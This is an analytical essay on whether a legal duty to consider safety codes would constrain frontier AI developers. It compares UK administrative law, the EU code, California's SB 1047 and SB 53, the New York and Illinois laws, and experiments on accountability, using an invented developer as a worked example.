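# Can a legal duty merely to consider safety codes constrain frontier AI developers?

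## What a duty to consider a code requires

A duty to consider is a legal duty to take something into account before acting, without having to follow it. British statutes usually express this duty with the words "have regard to". One typical provision, *Duty of English local authority to have regard to guidance*, requires an English local authority, when carrying out its duties under the regulations, to have regard to any guidance the Secretary of State gives. A variant, "due regard", requires as much attention as the circumstances demand. The duty often applies to a code of practice, a published set of recommended measures that a public authority issues or approves but that is not itself law.

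Many duties to consider a code fall on councils, health authorities and other public bodies. A less familiar question is whether such a duty would change how the private companies that build the most capable AI models behave. The answer depends partly on who those companies are and what a safety code would recommend.

### Frontier developers and safety codes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, so the frontier moves as models improve. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under the obligations it deals with, according to their statement accompanying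 the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code. Legislators need a measurable threshold and have tended to base it on the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a Californian statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the EU code's safety chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter centres on risk assessment, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a cycle for a developer to complete before it puts a model on the market. The developer identifies the severe risks, analyses each one, and judges whether it is acceptable against criteria fixed beforehand.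 If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists four risks that are included by default: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

Safety codes also tend to recommend that qualified evaluators independent of the developer test the model. The British document of 2023 explains that outsiders can help verify a company's claims about its own product. Codes commonly cover security too, which chiefly means protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also cover incident reporting. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a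 serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The industry has already put much of this in writing. Several frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks. But as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework.

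### Why a legislature might stop short of a binding rule

The technology changes quickly, which is one reason for a legislature to hesitate before ordering companies to take these measures. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, advised British legislators to leave most technical detail, such as thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats, to competent authorities rather than put it in primary legislation. The EU's computing threshold shows how a detail set in legislation can become outdated. It covered a handful of models when the AI Act passed, but by July 2025 the code's drafters were warning that hundreds might cross it within a few years. They wanted regular reviews of the code itself, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

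The standards are also underdeveloped. The UK government conceded in 2023 that, because the science of AI evaluation was still "nascent", a fixed set of tests was unlikely to detect every identified risk reliably. The EU code, published two years later, likewise states that working out the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". A legislature that writes a particular test into law may therefore pick the wrong one, and companies would have to keep running it.

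The fear of driving companies away was also an issue in British politics in December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated alone, and that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported that Reynolds said in the same interview that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Officials also worried that, if a new regulator were created, the country's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, might lose its early access to American ones. California's legislators had faced a similar problem, and after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill, they turned to one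 that a California State Assembly analysis called "very light-touch".

These arguments do not all favour a duty to consider. The pace of change is a reason to put the detail in a code, which an authority can revise quickly, instead of in a statute. It does not settle how much force the code should have, since a legislature could require companies to follow the current edition. The thinness of the standards is a better argument for letting companies depart from the code. A duty to consider is easy to satisfy, so it is unlikely to make companies leave, but people doubt that it would achieve much for the same reason.

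Britain has instead relied on developers' goodwill. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026, according to Rough (2026), *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. A month later, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the state will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when official testers and the company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps that it wanted legislation to fill, including independent verification, safety evidence before release and mandatory incident reporting, all of which are standard parts of a safety code. A duty to consider a code would fall somewhere between such legislation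 and the present voluntary arrangement.

### Five strengths of legal force

A legislature can give the same code very different legal weight. From weakest to strongest:

1. Voluntary code: a developer may follow the code or ignore it, and no statute attaches a consequence to the choice.
2. Duty to consider: a developer must take the code into account before acting, and may then depart from it.
3. Comply or explain: a developer must either follow the code or state publicly why it has not.
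4. Code with evidential effect: a court or regulator treats following the code, or departing from it, as evidence of whether the developer met some other legal duty.
5. Binding rule: a developer must do what the rule prescribes, and failure is itself a breach of the law.

The 2023 British document is a purely voluntary code. Its preface states that the government is "not suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of policies. The UK government later issued a code on the cyber security of AI, which is also voluntary.

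At a minimum, a duty to consider a document requires a body to take it into account and understand it correctly. In the Legal Action Group's report of *R v North Derbyshire Health Authority ex p Fisher*, a 1997 dispute over a health circular, the judge said that an authority with a duty only to take guidance into account was open to challenge if it failed to consider the guidance, misread it or misapplied it. English courts have often also expected public bodies to have cogent reasons for any departure. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that, in the Irish courts' view, a duty to have regard to a document does not automatically include a duty to give reasons for giving it little weight. Forceful language in the document, such as repeated use of "must", does not strengthen the duty either, so a drafter who wants a stricter duty has to put it in the statute.

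A duty to consider differs from comply or explain in that it carries no obligation to give reasons. A Welsh statute imposes the stronger duty. Under its provisions headed *Guidance and directions in relation to the purpose of this Act*, an authority must follow official guidance unless it thinks there is good reason not to, decides on an alternative policy and issues a policy statement. The EU code similarly requires a developer that used no independent evaluator to justify the omission in its report on the model, though this explanation goes to the regulator and not to the public.

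The evidential effect of following a code is easy to overstate. AI Frontiers describes companies that follow the EU code as gaining a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators will assume they are obeying the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote into the code that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Either way, signing is voluntary but has legal value, so the same document can fall at more than one point on the scale, depending on the consequences that the surrounding law attaches to it.

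British administrative law illustrates how binding rules differ from guidance. Ministers can issue directions as well as guidance. The Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher, explains in its practitioners' text that directions are mandatory, whereas an authority may diverge from guidance if it has a sufficiently cogent reason.

### Judicial review, negligence and burden of proof

Most of the law on duties to consider comes from judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021), a guide for officials, lists the usual grounds of challenge, including exceeding a legal power, skipping a mandatory procedure, ignoring a relevant consideration, bias, and a decision so unreasonable that it is unlawful. The body itself generally decides how much weight to give a consideration.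 The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Legal Case 2* reproduces a judgment on "due regard" holding that the authority weighs the competing factors, including economic and practical ones, and the court intervenes only if the weighing was irrational.

A claimant who proves a breach may still get no remedy. In judicial review in England and Wales, a judge must refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the unlawful conduct, unless an exceptional public interest justifies granting one. Judicial review also ordinarily applies only to bodies that exercise public functions, and frontier developers do not obviously exercise them.

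Negligence law, under which people claim compensation for harm caused by someone's carelessness, applies to private companies. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person in that position would have done, and so caused the harm. Courts look to reasonable practice, which may be stricter than common practice, so a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors omitted the same precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes from this that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. The paper also describes this more modestly as "potential legal weight", which is the safer claim because a court would still have to accept that a given standard describes reasonable conduct.

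The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a civil case it usually rests on the claimant, who must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A legislature can shift it with a rebuttable presumption, which requires a court to treat a fact as true unless the other side disproves it. This shift could matter a good deal in AI cases because the developer holds most of the evidence about what it tested and found, while an injured outsider may have almost none.

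### What it means to constrain a developer

A law constrains a developer if it causes a substantive change in what the developer does, such as running a test, adding a safeguard or delaying a release, that would not otherwise have happened. Writing a memo only because a statute requires one does not count, because the memo by itself makes nobody outside the company safer. Procedural compliance means doing and documenting the required steps, whatever the company decides in the end. It may lead to substantive change, for instance if writing the memo leads an executive to notice a problem, but it is not evidence that the change took place.

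A law can constrain a developer in this sense without compelling it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that under voluntary commitments, no institution can compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. A duty to consider a code would not create that power either, but it could still constrain a company that feared a lawsuit or bad publicity, or one whose safety staff used the code to win an internal argument. However, the law constrains a developer only if the developer acts differently than it would have without the law. A developer that was going to commission outside testing anyway has not been constrained, however closely its conduct matches the code.

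### An invented example

Suppose a statute requires frontier developers to have regard to a safety code that recommends outside testing before release. Larkfield, an imaginary developer, has a new model ready. Its managers read the code, discuss the recommendation and record their discussion on a single page. Larkfield then releases the model without the testing because a rival is about to launch.

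Larkfield has a record showing that it considered the code, but it released the model without any testing by outsiders. If the record is good enough, Larkfield has complied procedurally without changing its conduct. Under a purely voluntary code, it would not have needed the record. Under a comply-or-explain rule, it would have had to tell the public that it skipped a safety test to keep up with a competitor, and some managers would rather run the test than publish that. If the code had evidential effect, the omission could count against Larkfield in a later case about whether it took proper care. A binding rule would have made the release itself unlawful.

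According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU code excuses a developer from outside testing in two situations, when the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or when the developer could not find a qualified evaluator. Larkfield's stated reason, a rival's launch date, fits neither. A bare duty to consider the code contains no such list, so whether commercial urgency is an acceptable reason for departing from it is open to argument. The facts also do not show whether outside testers would have found a problem with the model, which has harmed no one so far.

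## Duties to consider in AI laws and bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, which included a duty much like the one Larkfield faced. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Under section 22603(i), a developer carrying out its other obligations "shall consider industry best practices and applicable guidance". The guidance could come from the federal AI Safety Institute, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), California's Government Operations Agency, or "other reputable standard-setting organizations".

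Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no court had to decide what "consider" meant in it. The clause is still worth reading closely because the legislature chose that word after starting with a much stronger one.

### How "implement" became "consider" in SB 1047

The early drafts used a defined term, "covered guidance". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version, lists what the term covered: guidance from NIST and from a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division, industry best practices, and safety standards from standard-setting organisations. Best practices included the precautions of companies with comparable models and standards that experts in universities and non-profits generally recognised. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out certain hazardous capabilities,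 and it had to "incorporate" all covered guidance in that decision. If it could not rule them out, it had to "implement all covered guidance".

Earlier versions required developers to follow guidance. Read literally, the requirement was so broad that it could have made one cautious company's testing procedure compulsory for its rivals. If two standards bodies had recommended incompatible procedures, a developer would have had to implement both.

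By 5 June the California Legislature had narrowed the definition to official guidance and the practices of comparable developers, dropping standard-setting organisations and outside experts. Developers still had to implement everything the definition covered. Their safety protocols also had to meet any further criteria that the Frontier Model Division set in guidance, which gave the new office something close to a power to make rules.

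The change appeared two weeks later in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 18 June. Its marked-up text of the bill strikes out "covered guidance" and the requirement to implement it, and says instead that a developer "shall consider applicable guidance". The analysis explains the other main amendments one by one but gives no reason for this one. Its closest explanation is a line about various wording changes to clarify the bill's scope and requirements.

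The committee was careful about verbs. The existing draft required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the analysis quoted a dictionary to show that this might only oblige a company to try. The committee replaced the phrase with a flat prohibition. It also made independent audits compulsory and abolished an exemption for models that developers had certified as safe. Together, the amendments gave developers more freedom over methods but less over outcomes. The committee may have been reluctant to impose all relevant guidance on every covered model once the exemption was gone, but this is a guess.

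The California Legislature kept the new wording in the version of 3 July. It amended the bill again in August, as Calvin described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. These amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and moved its job of issuing safety guidance to the Government Operations Agency. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. The final text restored the reference to industry best practices, which had disappeared in June, but only required developers to consider them.

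*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls the agency's guidance "voluntary" and paraphrases the clause as saying that developers "should" consider it. "Voluntary" is fair, since developers could reject the guidance after considering it. But "should" is too weak, because the bill used "shall", so developers could not lawfully ignore the guidance.

### What a breach of SB 1047's duty would have cost

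Besides considering guidance, a developer had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and keep a model off the market if the risk was unreasonable. Guidance would have informed how it met these other duties. A company that rejected NIST's advice on testing would still have needed some other way to show reasonable care.

The California Legislature listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" in judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed its risks. The bill thus gave express evidential weight to competitors' protocols but not to official guidance such as NIST's, though a court could presumably have considered that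 guidance anyway.

From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with all of section 22603, including the duty to consider. A senior officer would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. An auditor could therefore have asked for evidence that somebody had read the guidance, but the clause did not require the developer to record its reasoning or justify departing from the guidance.

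Penalties were a weaker point. The Attorney General could seek to fine a developer only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

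A failure to consider guidance would rarely have met that condition. To connect the harm to the failure, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer would have acted differently had it read the guidance. The developer could have replied that it would have read the guidance and rejected it, as the law allowed. Without harm or imminent risk, the Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. But as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

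The bill imposed a similar duty to consider on companies that operate large computing clusters, but those companies faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation whether or not anyone suffered harm. A company renting out computers could therefore have been fined for ignoring guidance in circumstances where the company training the model could not. This difference looks like a drafting accident.

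In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. The veto is therefore no evidence about whether the duty was too strong or too weak.

### SB 53 and the duty to describe

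Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which has applied since January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It does not tell developers to consider guidance. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

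The Act only requires a developer to explain its approach to outside standards, whatever that approach is, but it requires the developer to comply with its own framework. A developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can pursue.

SB 53 places its express duties to consider on the state. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing on incident reports. The Department of Technology must take five factors into account when it recommends changes to the Act's definitions.

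Guidance can become binding under one part of the Act, but only if the developer agrees to follow it. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it is treated as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it meets the document's requirements. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law, even if the guidance is not binding under federal law.

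### Could a company lawfully describe doing almost nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company must promise. The group says a large developer could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The California State Assembly analysis gives this some support, since it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce such risks. The word "whether" seems to allow a developer to say that it does not.

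A developer that published a page announcing it has no protocols would be taking a real legal risk under the Act. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Such a page is arguably not a framework, and failing to publish a compliant framework carries a penalty. The legislature also instructed courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes.

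But the definition sets no standard for quality. A company would still have protocols if it set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, committed to one brief test, and explained that it consults national standards when it finds them useful. The objection is therefore probably right that the Act requires very little, but wrong that it requires nothing. The legislature seems to have understood this. It stated in its findings that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the Act contains no general duty to take such care.

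The group's second complaint is that a company can abandon a commitment simply by publishing a new policy. However, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification as well as the new version, both within 30 days. The Act sets no standard for the justification, though, and a company can change its framework up to 30 days before explaining why.

Suppose Larkfield were large enough to come under SB 53. If its framework promised outside testing before every release, launching without that testing would be a violation. Larkfield could lawfully skip the testing by amending the framework the day before launch, but it would have to publish a reason. The true reason, a rival's launch date, would be embarrassing. An invented reason could bring a separate penalty, because the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic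 risk. If the framework had promised outside testing only "where appropriate", Larkfield could probably skip it without amending the framework.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it gives outsiders information they can use. SB 53 produces a dated public document and, with each new frontier model from a large developer, a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, whereas a bare duty to consider may produce only an internal memo. The Attorney General can compare a developer's conduct with its promises without having to prove what good practice would have been. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself accepts that the law holds developers to their own commitments. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so an injured person could try to use a developer's framework as evidence in a negligence case.

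This reply is persuasive for definite promises. It is weaker if companies respond by promising less, which they have reason to do because a vague commitment is harder to break. The fine is unlikely to change their minds, since the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company first counts as large. Violations are also hard to detect. The advocacy group notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, and they are the people most likely to know of one.

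### New York and Illinois

Americans for Responsible Innovation cited New York's RAISE Act as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes in January, replaced that version with an article focused on transparency. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Global Relay, a publisher on regulatory compliance, quotes Gounardes as saying that developers must comply with plans that "describe in detail how they handle" safety standards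 and best practices. The words "in detail" make this slightly more demanding than California's version, but a developer can still choose its own approach. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled largely on the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains that the auditor must have access to unredacted material and must report on whether the developer substantially complied. The audits address the complaint about verification but do much less about weak promises, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed an undemanding framework. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit obligations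 start in January 2028.

As of December 2026, California is the only one of the three states that can enforce its framework duty. All three laws face some uncertainty because President Trump has ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, Global Relay reported. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because the developers they cover operate in all three states.

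### Britain's proposed duty on regulators

Britain's main proposal for a duty to consider in AI law concerned regulators, not developers. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, would apply the principles within their own fields, at first without any statutory obligation. The government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, when parliamentary time allowed.

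The government acknowledged in the white paper that a regulator could have due regard to a principle and still conclude, using its expert judgement, that its sector needed no action. It nevertheless thought that a duty would strengthen regulators' mandate and give them a reason to apply the principles where relevant. It also reserved the right to drop the proposed duty if the voluntary arrangement worked.

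The effect on a frontier developer would have been indirect at best. A regulator would have had to consider the principles, decide to act, and then find a power that applied to the company. Finding that power would often have been the hardest step, because Britain had no regulator responsible for overseeing the training of general-purpose models.

In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government left the duty on hold. Ministers preferred a non-statutory approach because it was easier to adapt while the system was new, and they promised to keep the question under review. They asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Ministers were more open to legislation on the most capable general-purpose models, and discussed binding requirements for developers of these models once the risks were better understood.

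Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, tried to move faster with a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority, which "must have regard" to a set of principles close to those in the white paper. One of them is that any business developing, deploying or using AI should test it thoroughly and transparently. Although this principle describes what companies should do, the legal duty to have regard to it belongs to the Authority, so a developer that skipped its tests would not breach that clause. The bill would bind companies directly through other kinds of duties, including regulations requiring AI businesses to let accredited third parties audit their systems.

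### The British debate in late 2026

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 said in its first King's Speech that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill to do so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for statutory duties in *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (HC 689), while Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against legislating alone.

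Ministers accept that safety matters, and the disagreement is over whether to compel developers to act on it. In a transcript of evidence published by UK Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan argued that Britain would capture the benefits of AI only if people adopted it with trust.

A duty to consider a code would avoid most of what worries ministers but do little to satisfy the committee, because a developer could consider a recommendation to share its model with official testers and then decline.

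The American laws also weaken Reynolds's argument about acting alone, at least for some measures. A large developer that already publishes a safety framework to comply with California law would give up little by publishing the same document under a British statute. The argument is stronger against compulsory testing before release, which SB 53 does not require.

### Where each text falls on the scale

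The table uses the five strengths of legal force. Some texts appear more than once because their clauses differ in strength. SB 53 and similar texts do not fit the scale neatly. They require a developer to publish its approach to outside standards, which resembles comply or explain, but they set no particular code as the default and do not require the developer to justify each departure.

| Text | Who is under the duty | What the text requires | Strength |
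|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, drafts of March to early June 2024 | Developers of covered models without a safety determination or exemption | "Implement all covered guidance" | Binding rule (never enacted) |
| SB 1047 as passed, section 22603(i) | Developers of covered models | "Shall consider" best practices and guidance | Duty to consider (vetoed) |
| SB 1047 as passed, reasonable-care factors | Developers of covered models | Comparison with other developers' protocols is "relevant but not conclusive" | Evidential effect, for rivals' practice and not for a code (vetoed) |
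| SB 53, outside standards | Large frontier developers | Describe the approach to incorporating them | Closest to comply or explain |
| SB 53, own framework | Large frontier developers | "Comply with" it | Binding rule, on terms the developer writes |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | Large frontier developers | Describe in detail the handling of standards, and comply with the plan | As SB 53; enforcement from January 2027 |
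| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish and implement a framework, with an annual independent audit | As SB 53, with outside verification; from January 2028 |
| British white paper, 2023 | Regulators | "Due regard" to five principles | Duty to consider (proposed); developers under no new duty |
| Lord Holmes's bill, principles | A new AI Authority | "Must have regard" to principles | Duty to consider (not enacted) |
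| Lord Holmes's bill, audits | AI businesses | Allow accredited third parties to audit | Binding rule, through regulations (not enacted) |
| *Guardrails for growth*, 2026 | Frontier developers | Legislation on verification, safety evidence and incident reports | Binding rule (recommended) |

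## Theory and experiments on having to justify a decision

SB 1047's duty to consider guidance never took effect, so nobody has observed how a frontier developer behaves under such a duty. The closest experimental evidence comes from psychologists, who since the 1970s have asked people to make judgements and told some of them that they would have to explain themselves. Before applying these results to a company like Larkfield, we need to explain how a duty could affect a decision that the company remains free to make.

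### How considering a code could change a decision

The duty could give a developer new information. Someone at Larkfield has to read the code and may learn of a test the company had not thought of running. This works only if the code contains something new to the developer and the person who reads it can reach whoever decides on the release. A leading developer may already know more about testing its models than the code's drafters do. A newer company with a small safety team has more to learn.

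The duty could also help a company's own safety staff. An engineer who wants outside testing could tell busy managers that the law requires them to discuss the recommendation, instead of asking for a favour, and the company's lawyers would probably support her. But the managers would only have to hear her out. She would also need access to them before they decide and enough job security to press the point, and a company with no safety staff would have nobody to make the argument.

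Writing reasons down can also affect a decision. A bare duty to consider does not usually require written reasons, but a careful lawyer would advise Larkfield to keep a record in case anyone later asks for proof. A reason such as "our rival launches on Tuesday" may look worse on paper than it sounded in the meeting. However, this can change the decision only if the managers write their reasons before they decide, rather than leaving the legal department to draft them afterwards.

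Finally, managers may decide differently because they expect someone else, such as a regulator, a judge or a future board, to read the record. For this to work, the reader needs a legal right to see the record, enough expertise to recognise a poor reason, and the power to act on it. A bare duty to consider guarantees none of these. Written reasons probably have much less effect if no outsider will read them, though the duty could still inform managers or strengthen safety staff.

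### Symbolic compliance

A company can also respond by building procedures that look like obedience. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) describes this happening in American anti-discrimination law. Employers set up grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies, which became symbols of compliance first inside the organisations and later among judges. The researchers call this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help determine what courts think the law requires.

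Krieger, Best and Edelman later analysed a representative sample of federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that the employer had not discriminated. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so sympathy for employers probably does not explain it. The correlation does not measure how many cases judges decided wrongly, because employers with good procedures may also have discriminated less.

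In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec made a similar argument about corporate wrongdoing in general. In many fields, American law reduces a company's liability if it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec argued that companies can easily copy the outward features of an effective programme, and that courts struggle to tell whether a programme works, particularly after the event. A company might run an ineffective programme because breaking the law is profitable, or because its managers gain from the misconduct and bear few of the losses. Krawiec accepted that most managers are probably sincere, but even sincere companies have to buy the same expensive procedures to protect themselves.

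A duty to consider is in one way more vulnerable to this criticism than anti-discrimination law. That law prohibits discrimination itself, so an employer's policy can be a sham, and a claimant can try to prove that discrimination happened despite it. Larkfield's page of minutes is not a sham in that sense, because the duty demands only that the company consider the code. But other people may read more into the page than it contains. A minister might cite it as proof that the industry is following the code, or a judge in a later negligence case might accept it as evidence of care.

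Symbolic procedures may still come to have some real effect. If Larkfield appoints an officer to write its records, that officer will read the code and may start to believe in it. Field studies of firms could show how often this happens.

### Competition between developers

Managers who find the code convincing may still be unwilling to follow it alone. Suppose Larkfield and its rival would each accept a month's delay for outside testing if the other did the same. If only one of them waits, the other can take its customers by launching early. The companies are then in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, where each has a reason to skip the testing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both tested.

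A binding rule, if properly enforced, solves the problem by making the early launch unlawful for everyone. A duty to consider does almost nothing to solve it, because each company knows its rival may read the code and reject it.

This model leaves out customers who care about safety and companies that compete repeatedly. If large buyers asked for independent test results, Larkfield could lose business by skipping the test. Two developers might also keep testing as long as each could see the other doing so. In both cases, outsiders would need to know who has departed from the code, but a duty to consider the code does not require a company to tell them.

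Competition also affects when managers consider the safety code. A company may announce a launch date to investors months ahead, so that its managers read the code only after they have committed to that date. According to the experiments, they could then end up defending their decision instead of reviewing it.

### Audience and timing

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* to find out when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure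 to defend what they have already said or done.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the effects of audience and timing together. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their views to stay completely confidential. Others expected to justify them to another participant whose own views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards.

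Coders then rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A person who gave only one side of an issue scored 1, and a person who recognised two sides without connecting them scored 3. The averages were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
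| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people think in more complex ways only if they did not know what the audience believed and had not yet committed themselves. After they had taken a position, it made their thinking less complex, and they concentrated on reasons why they were right. People who knew the audience's views in advance moved towards those views if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. In that group, the average on a seven-point scale of liberalism was 5.5 for those expecting a liberal listener, 4.4 for those expecting a conservative one and 4.8 for those expecting nobody. Among people who took a position first, the expected audience made no significant difference.

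These effects are modest. Even the best group averaged only about 2, and complex thinking can still be wrong. But the effect of commitment fits an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe. In it, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board.

But when a safety code is published, managers know what its drafters want. The experiment suggests that managers who had not yet committed themselves would move towards the code without thinking about the issue in more complex ways. A legislature that wants companies to follow the code might be quite happy with that, even though a psychologist interested in independent judgement would count it as a failure. However, the participants gave up nothing by changing the opinions they expressed, while a company that delays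 a launch loses money.

### Answering for the process or for the result

Managers can hold people responsible for how they reach a decision (process accountability) or for how it turns out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe this as a choice organisations often face. A duty to consider safety codes is a fairly pure case of process accountability, while liability for harm is closer to outcome accountability.

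*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made estimates from several pieces of information. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information contributes separately to the answer, but not in more complex tasks, where the pieces interact. These results challenged the view, then held by many researchers, that process accountability was better in general. Deciding whether a model is safe to release seems closer to the complex tasks, since a safeguard that works well alone may fail in combination with a new capability.

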